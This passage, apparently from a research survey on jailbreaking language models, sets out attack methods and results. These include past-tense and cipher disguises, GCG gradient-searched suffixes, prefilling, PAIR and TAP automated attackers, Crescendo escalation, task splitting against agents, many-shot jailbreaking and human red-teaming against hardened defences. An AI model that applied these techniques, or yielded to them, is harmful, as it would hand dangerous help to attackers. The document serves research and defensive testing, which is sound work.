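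A model can identify a request as potentially harmful and still answer it. The past-tense attack succeeded on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% of requests to o1-preview, two early reasoning models from OpenAI. In successful cases, the summary of the model's reasoning often included a statement that the request might be harmful, but the model answered anyway because the question was about history. The answers tended to be vaguer than those of ordinary models.

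Complicated disguises used to make models worse at the task itself, which gave defenders some comfort because even a successful attack produced a less useful answer. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured this loss at Anthropic by applying 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to harmless biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost only 7.7%. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

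The results from Zhu and colleagues undermine the hope that a disguise elaborate enough to work will also spoil the answer. Their questions were harmless, so they weren't measuring whether the models would refuse a dangerous request. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers.

Greater model ability seems to help defenders against simple, obvious disguises, and to help attackers with forms that look normal or that nobody has trained the model to distrust. It also makes each successful attack more valuable. Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter that can't read Base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it. This is still a problem. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) examined SAGE, an inexpensive defence that modifies prompts before the model receives them. Encoding the requests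 raised the number of harmful behaviours that got through from 7 to 67, while varying the wording of the encoded prompts had no detectable further effect.

### Counting the combinations

These forms can be combined, so their number multiplies. NLLB, an open translation model from Meta, handles 200 languages. Chen and colleagues used 21 ciphers, which makes 22 options if the attacker can also use none. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju used three unusual output formats, or four options with ordinary prose. That gives

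200 × 22 × 4 = 17,600

ways of writing a single request. A suite with 100 requests would need 1.76 million prompts to cover them all. Adding the 40 persuasion techniques of Zeng and colleagues, or none, would multiply this by 41.

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju were fairly thorough by the standards of published tests, but they tried at most 14 forms of each request, which is less than 0.1% of 17,600.

Most of these combinations are useless to an attacker, so the count overstates the problem. A model that can barely process Guarani won't be able to process it in Morse code, and some ciphers only work with the Latin alphabet. But even if 99% of the forms fail for reasons like these, 176 remain for each request, more than 12 times as many as the test covered.

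Testers don't need to try every form if they know which ones behave alike. A model that refuses in Zulu will probably refuse in Xhosa, for example, so testers could try just one of the two. They have some idea of which forms behave alike when the languages are related, but the past-tense result was a surprise, and a suite with hundreds of translations and no past-tense questions would have missed it.

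The list also keeps growing. When Wei and colleagues asked GPT-4 to devise its own way of disguising requests, it produced Spanish with some letters replaced by symbols, a combination few testers would have thought to include. GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow ROT13, a simple cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, but they warned that later models might, so a test suite that leaves out ciphers current models can't read may be incomplete for the next model.

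## Optimised suffixes and automated search

The jailbreaks described so far depend on a person, or a language model imitating one, thinking of a story or a disguise. A computer can also find a jailbreak by trial and error, repeatedly changing a prompt and keeping the changes that bring the model closer to complying. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a short string of text, called a suffix, that usually looks like gibberish.

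### How the search works

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply with a compliant opening. For the earlier request about the detective novel, the opening might be "Sure, here is the name of the murderer". The search tries to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

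L(s) = −log p(t | q, s)

Here q is the user's request, s is the suffix, t is the chosen opening, and p(t | q, s) is the probability that the model starts its reply with exactly t when given q and s. This probability is the product of the probabilities of each token in t, given all the text before that token. Because of the minus sign, a more probable opening gives a smaller loss. For example, if a suffix raises the probability from 0.01% to 40%, the loss falls from 9.2 to 0.9.

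Zou and colleagues aimed the search at the opening of a compliant answer and relied on the model to continue from there. They didn't target a complete harmful answer because many different answers would serve the attacker, and a target written for one request wouldn't help with others. They also made the opening restate the request. If the target were just "Sure", the search could succeed with a suffix that changed the subject, such as one asking for a joke instead.

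Searching over text is hard because tokens can't be changed slightly, as pixels can in an attack on an image classifier. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 640,000 ways to change just one token of a 20-token suffix. GCG uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements at each position would lower the loss most. The estimate is rough, so the search picks 512 of the promising replacements at random, runs the model on each and keeps the best. It then repeats from the new suffix. Zou and colleagues ran 500 rounds, testing about 256,000 suffixes.

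A suffix found this way may work on only one request. To find a universal jailbreak, Zou and colleagues summed the losses for 25 requests, adding each new request once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They summed losses across several models in the same way.

### Success on open models and transfer to closed ones

Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on Vicuna-7B, an open model, and another on Llama-2-7B-Chat. On 100 requests that the search hadn't used, the suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 84% on Llama 2. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that tries changes at only one position in the suffix at each step, did equally well on Vicuna but reached only 35% on Llama 2.

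Other researchers got very different results with GCG on the same Llama 2 model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports a success rate of 36.5% on one set of harmful requests and 65.6% on another. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) reports 2%. The grader used in the second paper missed nearly half of the jailbreaks in a check against human labels, but that can't explain the whole gap. A success rate for GCG therefore depends on the experiment as well as the model.

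GCG needs white-box access, so only the developer can run it directly on a closed model. But Zou and colleagues found that suffixes made on open models sometimes worked on closed ones, an effect called transfer. They made three suffixes using Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of open models, and a fourth by joining the three. The table shows the results on 388 new requests.

| Model | Direct request | Best of the three short suffixes | At least one of the four |
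|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The PaLM-2 figures favour the attacker, because Zou and colleagues sampled eight replies and counted a success if any was harmful. The researchers suggest that the suffixes transferred well to the GPT models because Vicuna's training data included ChatGPT's outputs. The choice of open models also mattered, as suffixes made on Vicuna alone succeeded on 2.6% of requests to Claude 1, compared with 37.6% for the suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco together.

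More searching didn't always help. In one run, transfer to closed models improved for about the first half of the search and then got worse, while the loss on the open models kept falling slowly. The suffix was apparently becoming too specialised to the models it was optimised on. Rewording failed requests by hand did help. One researcher spent up to 30 seconds on each request for which the suffixes had failed with GPT-3.5, and got nearly all of them to work.

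Suffixes transferred much less often in tests by Chao and colleagues, who made them only on Vicuna and used newer versions of some of the closed models. Of the suffixes that worked on Vicuna, 57% also worked on GPT-3.5, but only 4% worked on GPT-4 and none worked on Llama 2 or either of two Claude models. The two studies used different graders and different numbers of suffixes, so the lower rate on GPT-4 doesn't prove that OpenAI had fixed the weakness.

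### Why the opening matters so much

GCG can succeed by controlling only the first few words of a reply because, in many models, safety training mostly affects those words. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. They sent 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then tested the base version of the model, which has had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests when it wrote the whole reply itself, but to only 2.1% when they started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot".

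Training can make a model look safe by teaching it little more than how to start a refusal. A model usually continues a response the way it began, whether by refusing or complying, because ordinary text follows the same pattern.

The probability of a harmful answer is the product of two factors:

p(answer | q) = p(first token | q) × p(the rest | q, first token)

Suppose training reduces the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is then 0, so a tester who sends plain requests sees only refusals. But an attacker who can force the first token still gets the whole answer. Qi and colleagues warn that a model trained like this "can appear safe in pre-deployment testing".

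Prefilling, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply, can test how close real models come to this extreme case. Some developers offer it as a feature, and anyone can do it with a downloaded model. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

Ordinary safety training leaves this gap because people who write example responses don't start giving bomb-making instructions and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning doesn't help much either, because it scores the model's own replies, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to penalise.

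Qi and colleagues tried to close the gap by writing the unnatural examples themselves. They fine-tuned the model on 256 harmful requests with replies that began harmfully and then switched to a refusal. The success rate of five-token prefilling fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, with only a slight loss of general usefulness. GCG's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on the other. The remaining successes suggest that a suffix can do more than make a reply begin harmfully.

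Later research found that safety training doesn't have to be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference training, tested on three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a harmful response, this training suppressed the unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, and it made the models more resistant to prefilling.

A model's activations may also continue to indicate that a response is harmful long after the opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the markers that normally open the model's turn into the middle of a response and examines the activations there. These activations distinguish harmful from harmless responses more clearly as the response gets longer. In such cases, the activations contain the information needed to stop, but training hasn't taught the model to use it in the middle of an answer.

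### A direction that carries refusal

Researchers have also looked for the refusal mechanism inside the model. A model's activations at any point are a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other:

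r = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

The result, r, is a direction in that space. The researchers calculated it at many points in each model and kept the version that affected refusals most.

In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing this direction from the activations made the models stop refusing most harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for the health benefits of yoga, one model replied that the information could be dangerous. These results show that refusal in these models depended on a single direction, although the interventions aren't jailbreaks because they change the model's internals.

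The refusal direction also helps explain what a suffix does. Arditi and colleagues measured the direction's strength in a small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, as the model processed 128 harmful requests. It was strong both for the plain requests and for the same requests with random text added. With an optimised suffix of the same length, it fell to about the level seen with harmless requests. The parts of the model that contributed most to the refusal direction had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This plausibly explains how a meaningless string can prevent a refusal, but the evidence comes from one suffix on one small model.

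The idea of a single direction now looks too simple. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of activation space, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction controlled refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crimes, of vague questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and some pairs of directions were almost unrelated. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model worded its refusal.

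Removing a direction had a less uniform effect. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

Arditi and colleagues had admitted that their direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), which reviews this research, Zhao and colleagues later found separate directions for whether a request is harmful and whether to refuse it, and a jailbreak could suppress the refusal direction while leaving the harm direction intact. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning models sometimes noted that a past-tense request might be harmful and answered it anyway. It also suggests that activation classifiers could catch some attacks that get past the model's own refusals.

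### From gibberish to fluent attacks

Gibberish suffixes have an obvious weakness, which is that they don't look like anything a normal user would type. Developers can detect them by measuring perplexity, or how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × log p(text))

where p(text) is the probability that the language model gives to the whole text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely ones. Ordinary English has a low perplexity and a random-looking string has a very high one, so a filter can reject prompts above some threshold. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, included a perplexity filter among the defences used to test GCG. The threshold can't be too strict, because honest users also paste in serial numbers,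 error messages and other text that a language model finds improbable.

A perplexity filter does little against attacks in fluent English. Chao and colleagues automated the search for such attacks with Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). Like Perez and colleagues' loop, PAIR uses one language model to attack another and a judge to grade the replies. When an attempt fails, the attacker receives the prompt, the reply and the verdict, then generates an explanation of what might be improved and a new prompt. The target receives each new prompt without the earlier ones.

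The instructions given to PAIR's attacker suggest logical appeals, endorsements by authorities or role-play. The first two come from the persuasion techniques of Zeng and colleagues. PAIR therefore searches through the kinds of framing that people had been inventing by hand. Chao and colleagues ran 30 searches for each request, with up to three prompts in each, for a maximum of 90 prompts.

| Target | Requests on which PAIR succeeded | Average prompts sent per success |
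|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude 1 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2 | 0% | – |

These rates are probably too low because of the judge used to score the responses. Chao and colleagues compared six possible judges with the majority view of three experts on 100 responses. They chose Llama Guard, an open classifier, because it rarely labelled harmless replies as jailbreaks, although it missed 47% of the real ones. GPT-4 missed only 7% but wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless replies.

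PAIR's low success rate on Llama 2 is weak evidence that the model was safe. Zeng and colleagues' persuasion attack, which allowed up to 400 prompts per request, succeeded on 92% of requests to the same model. The two tests also used different requests and graders, but a failed search mainly shows that one attacker could not find a jailbreak in a given number of attempts.

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) extends the same idea. At each step, its attacker writes several variations of a prompt, drops those that are off topic, and continues from the most promising of the rest. *Claudini* (2026), a study of automated attack research, credits PAIR and TAP with establishing the pattern that later attacks using language models follow.

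### Training the attacker

PAIR's attacker starts from scratch on every request. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning can improve with practice, but it may settle on one trick, as it did for Perez and colleagues. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes the same difficulty, with automated attackers either repeating known strategies or producing new ones that don't work. Part of the company's response, in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), was to have a capable model brainstorm a wide range of goals for the attacker.

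OpenAI has since used models trained as attackers on its own products. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, December 2025) describes one that looks for prompt injections against the agent in the Atlas browser. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues built OpenAI's strongest attacker so far, GPT-Red, from GPT-5.5, with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model (*GPT-Red*, 2026).

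GPT-Red learns through self-play against a group of defending models that train at the same time. In each round, GPT-Red receives a goal and a place to put its attack, such as a user message or the text of a web page. It can test drafts on the defender and see the results before submitting a final version. GPT-Red earns a reward if the final attack succeeds and obeys the rules of the scenario. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task, so it can't do well by refusing everything.

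The variety of defenders mattered, because in early experiments with a single defender the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies. Wallace and colleagues then trained an attacker against nine models and tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. Many didn't work on them. The attacker had learned to probe each model for its particular weaknesses, an ability that testers need and that a fixed list of attacks lacks.

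In OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a replica of a public prompt-injection contest, compared with 13% for human attackers. Part of this lead probably comes from being able to test draft attacks on the target. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's training, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could query the target first. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never considers.

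OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. This per-attempt rate is much weaker evidence of how the model handles requests for dangerous information. In an August 2026 addition to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI describes GPT-Red as particularly strong at finding prompt injections, and Wallace and colleagues say it has had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and images.

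GPT-Red's jailbreak training also excluded attacks that didn't resemble a plausible conversation. This stops the attacker from exploiting the scoring system, but presumably also steers the attacker away from gibberish suffixes and some of the stranger disguises. Wallace and colleagues regard suffix searches as a separate method that complements theirs.

Some evidence suggests that gains against direct prompt injection haven't carried over to jailbreaks. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier, but on OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test, it performed about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI is still revising the jailbreak test and treats the results as a rough guide.

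### What a tester needs

Outside testers rarely have a closed model's gradients, so to use GCG they must optimise suffixes on a similar open model and hope that the suffixes transfer. Three years after GCG appeared, Wallace and colleagues still list poor transfer to new models as a drawback of suffix searches, along with the need for white-box access and many queries.

At 256,000 trials per request, running a separate GCG search for each of 100 requests takes 25.6 million trials, while PAIR needs at most 9,000 prompts. Refining one attack in response to the target's replies also tends to work better than sending independent attempts, sometimes called Best-of-N sampling. When Wallace and colleagues compared the two with the same attacker and the same number of queries, refinement succeeded more often, especially when the number of queries was large. Large developers can afford much larger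 searches, as OpenAI's automated campaign on GPT-5.6 shows, but most academic testers can't.

AI agents are improving the search methods themselves. In *Claudini*, agents such as Claude Code received the code and results of more than 30 existing suffix searches and repeatedly wrote and tested new ones. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open classifier from OpenAI, the best new method succeeded on 80% of 40 held-out requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with 48% for the best existing method. Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning old ideas, and the agents did much worse without access to the earlier methods.

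Some of *Claudini*'s methods also worked on models that played no part in their development. The agents developed one method on three small models, using random strings as targets. It later achieved a 100% success rate in prompt injections against a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist them, compared with 82% for the best earlier method. Only the search method carried over, and it still had to run on the new model, with access to the gradients, to produce suffixes that worked there.

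A tester needs to run a new search for every model and every defence. A change to the model's weights, the developer's instructions or a filter can stop an old suffix from working while others, which a new search would find, still work. A stored suffix tests only the model it was made for and any others it happens to transfer to.

Fluent prompts transfer between models better than GCG suffixes do, but replaying old ones still understates what a new search can achieve. Of the PAIR prompts that worked on Vicuna, 27% also worked on GPT-4, while a new PAIR search aimed at GPT-4 succeeded on 48% of requests. A tester who had replayed the Vicuna GCG suffixes on that version of GPT-4 would have recorded a success rate of only 4%, and could easily have concluded that automated attacks were no longer much of a threat to the model.

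## Long conversations and long prompts

In an ordinary chat, unlike in a PAIR search, the model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. An attacker can therefore build up to a harmful request, and a message that would fail as the first turn may succeed as the fifth. Attackers can also split a task across conversations that look unrelated, or fill one very long prompt with a made-up conversation.

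### Gradual escalation

Suppose the reader of the detective novel asks which characters had a grudge against the victim, and the model lists several. The reader then asks for more about the second one, for that character's movements on the night of the murder, and finally for a short scene from that character's point of view. By the end, the model has given away the solution, even though no message asked for the murderer's name and the later ones mostly referred to things the model had already written.

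Russinovich, Salem and Eldan named this method Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). They compare it to the "foot-in-the-door" technique in psychology, where people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The user's messages contain little for an input filter to catch, because the model writes the harmful material.

Researchers tested how much the earlier turns mattered in a three-turn conversation that led Llama-2-70B to write a paragraph using a swear word. They measured how likely the model was to begin its last reply with "Sure", which usually meant it would comply. The probability was 99.9% after the full conversation but 17.3% without the first turn. It fell below 1% when the final message named the word instead of referring to the model's previous answer. This is one mild example on an old model, but it shows how much a message's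 effect can depend on what came before it.

In manual tests on seven chat systems and models, Crescendo succeeded on 69 of 70 combinations of system and task, with up to four attempts at each. In two of those successes, a filter in Google's Gemini app caught the answer after the model wrote it. Where the interface allowed it, the testers edited messages the model refused and tried again, which removed the refusals from the conversation.

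Russinovich and colleagues also automated the method, using GPT-4 to write each message based on the last reply. They made ten attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. Against GPT-4, 56% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded for 98% of requests. The corresponding figures for PAIR were 40% and 76%.

### Splitting a task into harmless parts

The reader could also learn the murderer's identity without getting the model to reveal it. In separate conversations, the reader asks who was in the house that night, who had a key to the greenhouse and who walks with a limp. Each answer is harmless by itself, but the reader can combine them to work out who the murderer is.

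A check on single messages can't stop this, because a poisoner's question may be identical to a chemistry student's. The evidence of harm is in the combination of questions, which the check doesn't examine.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a two-model version of this attack. A weak model with no safeguards splits the task into parts, a strong model with safeguards answers them, and the weak model combines the answers. The researchers wanted questions that the weak model couldn't answer and that well-guarded models would refuse. About 1% of their 4,800 candidate questions passed all the filters, leaving 50 multiple-choice biology questions. The table shows how often each method got the right answer from three of the strong models.

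| Strong model | Direct question | Crescendo | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 20.7% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 86.0% | 82.0% |

Splitting questions into parts helped most against the models that refused more often. Gemini answered most of the questions directly, so an attacker had less reason to disguise them. Some of the correct answers must be lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice, but the weak model alone did only about as well as chance. GPT-5 answered only about half of the parts, so splitting a question doesn't guarantee that every part will look harmless.

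The attack also works on agents, models that use tools to act on files, databases and other software. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built 253 harmful office tasks, such as falsifying an audit trail or stealing data, in a simulated company. GPT-4o split each task into about six steps so that no single instruction contained both an operation and the detail that made it harmful. The agent began each step with no memory of the others, as if the requests came from different accounts, but the changes it had made to the company's systems remained.

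Six of the seven agents tested refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when given the whole task at once, and completed at most 2.8%. When the tasks came in steps, those six refused at least one step in only 6% to 17% of tasks, and completed 43% to 68%. Most of the remaining failures were ordinary mistakes in using the software. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer of the split tasks than smaller models from the same companies, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking.

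It would be unfair to blame all of this on safety training. Three safety classifiers, shown the steps one at a time, labelled about 97% of them harmless, and people who checked a sample nearly always agreed. An agent that refused such steps would be useless for office work. The missing safeguard would assess requests together.

Brown and colleagues call this a stateful defence, which keeps a record of each user's recent requests and judges them together. The account reviews and data retention described earlier serve a similar purpose. An attacker can use several accounts, or models from several companies, so that no single record contains the whole task.

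### Many-shot jailbreaking

Through in-context learning, a model can learn a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. If a user shows it several sentences with their translations, for example, it will translate the next one. Many-shot jailbreaking uses this by filling the prompt with an invented conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another. The attacker puts the real request at the end, and the model continues the pattern by answering it.

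The attack became practical when developers lengthened the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million during 2023. For *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues had a model without harmlessness training write hundreds of examples, then tested prompts of up to about 70,000 tokens. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently on requests for violent, deceptive and other harmful content. The earlier attacks PAIR and transferred GCG suffixes had almost never worked against Claude 2.

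The effect of adding examples follows a power law:

−E[log P(harmful response | n examples)] = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side is the average loss, the same kind of quantity that GCG is designed to reduce, so a lower value means a more effective attack. C sets the starting difficulty, α sets how quickly the loss falls as n increases, and K is the floor on the loss.

The formula shows why tests with short prompts can mislead. In this invented example, α = 0.5, K = 0, and further safety training doubles C from 8 to 16. If every request behaves like the average one, the chance of a harmful response is as follows:

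| Examples in the prompt | Before the extra training | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 16 | 14% | 2% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% |

With one example, the training appears to make the model about 3,000 times safer. But the attacker can get back to 61% by making the prompt four times as long.

Anil and colleagues found this pattern in real training. Ordinary safety training raised the curve's starting point but didn't reduce α, and neither did training on many-shot attacks with up to ten examples. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a higher α, so they needed fewer examples. The examples didn't have to match the subject of the final request, such as weapons, provided they covered a wide enough range of topics.

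In one test with 205 examples, adding warnings before and after the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Anil and colleagues left the effect of these warnings on the model's usefulness to later research. Removing the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt would have much greater drawbacks. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a summary of the research, notes that harmless in-context learning follows similar power laws, so training that stops a model from learning from harmful examples might also stop it from learning from harmless ones.

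*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same power law in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) likens the effect of the examples to fine-tuning that gradually moves the model away from its safety training, and proposes counteracting it with a single safe example.

### Human testers against hardened models

The best-known evidence that single-turn tests miss these weaknesses comes from Li and colleagues at the data company Scale AI. They studied four defences, all built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that had resisted automated attacks well in published tests. RR and Cygnet alter the model's activations to make harmful output less likely. LAT trains the model to withstand disturbances to its activations, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through an answer.

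The human testers were experienced, and most had tested at least three leading language models before release. They used an ordinary chat window and had 30 minutes for each of 240 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. A second tester, and sometimes a third, could start again if the first attempt was only partly successful or a reviewer rejected it. An attack counted only if the tester, a reviewer and GPT-4o all judged it successful.

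The automated attacks, which included PAIR and GCG, each used a single turn. The "combined" column counts a request if any of these attacks succeeded on it.

| Defence | Human testers | Automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% |

Li and colleagues summarise this as more than 70% success against defences with reported single-digit rates. The 70% figure holds for three of the four defences, but people succeeded on only about half of the requests to RR. DERTA also did far worse against the automated attacks here than the summary's single-digit rates suggest. Because Cygnet was closed, its 0% figure comes from its developers' own tests and isn't directly comparable with the human result. A buyer who ranked the defences by their automated scores would still have put Cygnet ahead of RR, but the human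 testers had more success against Cygnet.

The successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. Scale AI published 537 of the successful conversations, which contain 2,912 prompts, an average of between five and six each. The collection also includes attacks on a model whose developers had tried to remove its hazardous biological knowledge. People's success rate in recovering that knowledge, measured across the questions, was 26 percentage points higher than that of all the automated attacks combined.

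The human attackers had several turns and the automated attacks had one, so the study can't show how much of the gap came from human skill and how much from longer conversations. Nearly 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn, but nobody checked whether the same people could have succeeded in one. The human attackers could also change the model's temperature, which controls how random its replies are. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a direct comparison of people with machines.

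Other experiments suggest that the multiple turns and the human attackers both mattered. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) describes automated Crescendo attacks on a model protected by circuit breakers, the technique behind RR and Cygnet. Single-turn attacks on that defence had succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average, but Crescendo got past it without a human attacker. People still beat the automated attack in Marx and Dunaiski's English tests, though, where both had several turns.

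### Automated attackers since then

Several research groups have tried to automate what the human testers did, and *AMT-X* (2026) describes the main attempts. GOAT chooses from a set of known techniques at each turn, ActorAttack plans its questions around a network of related "actors" that conceal the goal, and X-Teaming uses several cooperating agents to plan and revise the attack.

These methods now do poorly against leading models. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the three methods with one attempt at each of 159 HarmBench requests, and none succeeded more than 6.3% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. They then trained new attackers separately against each target. One of these, SEMA, writes all its messages before the conversation starts. Another, SEMA-Auto, reads each reply before writing the next message and decides when to stop.

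| Target | Crescendo | SEMA | SEMA-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 47.2% | 61.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.5% | 54.1% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.4% | 40.9% | 53.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.8% | 26.4% | 38.4% |

A tester who tried only Crescendo on GPT-6 Astra would have found a tenth as many failures as SEMA-Auto did. Feng and colleagues built SEMA-Auto from an open model with 7 billion parameters, so it isn't a powerful model.

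Training against the target seems to have mattered more than reading its replies. SEMA did far better than Crescendo, even though only Crescendo can react to the target's replies. The attacker TRACE, which was trained against GPT-6 Astra and read its replies, succeeded only 3.8% of the time. But SEMA-Auto beat SEMA by 12 to 19 percentage points on every target, so the replies help an attacker that has learned to use them.

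Some published success rates for multi-turn attacks are probably too high. Many of these attacks use a judge model to grade every reply and stop as soon as it reports success, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly approves 5% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, a ten-turn conversation with no harmful replies has a 40% chance of counting as a jailbreak. Feng and colleagues reduced this problem by grading the final reply from every attack with the same separate judges, though some of the older attacks had already used one of those judges while running.

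Giving the target tools can help or hinder the attacker. In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) ran three of these attacks on Llama-3.1-8B with and without simulated tools. With tools, Crescendo's success rate fell from 91% to 78% and X-Teaming's fell from 76% to 55.5%, while ActorAttack's rose from 51% to 56%. They suggest that tool calls interrupt the gradual build-up that Crescendo and X-Teaming depend on. The model is small, so leading agents may behave differently. But a safety score from ordinary chat doesn't carry over to the same model working as an agent. Serious misuse of agents, such as a cyberattack, may also take hundreds of steps.

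### Why test suites neglect long attacks

A fixed test suite works best when each test is a single message. In a conversation, the model's reply at turn *t* depends on everything before it, which *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, expresses as

rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

Here M is the model, qₜ is the user's message and Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far, including the model's replies. When testers replay a stored conversation on a new model, they can keep every qₜ the same, but H changes as soon as the new model gives a different answer. In the detective example, the user's second message is a question about the second character on the list. If the new model lists the characters in another order, the rest of the conversation is about the wrong suspect. Scale AI's public collection contains only the testers' side of each conversation, so anyone who replays it runs into this problem.

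Testers could write a different follow-up for each kind of reply, but the number of messages grows quickly. If they allow for three kinds of reply at each turn, a five-turn attack needs 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 messages. For 100 requests, they would have to write 12,100 messages, though each conversation would use only five.

Feng and colleagues found some evidence that fixed conversations transfer poorly between models. They trained versions of SEMA and SEMA-Auto on Llama-3.1-8B alone, then tried them on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The success rate of SEMA's prewritten conversations fell from 73% to 43%, while that of SEMA-Auto, which reads the model's replies, fell only from 77% to 67%. But TRACE, which also reads the replies, fell from 77% to 30%.

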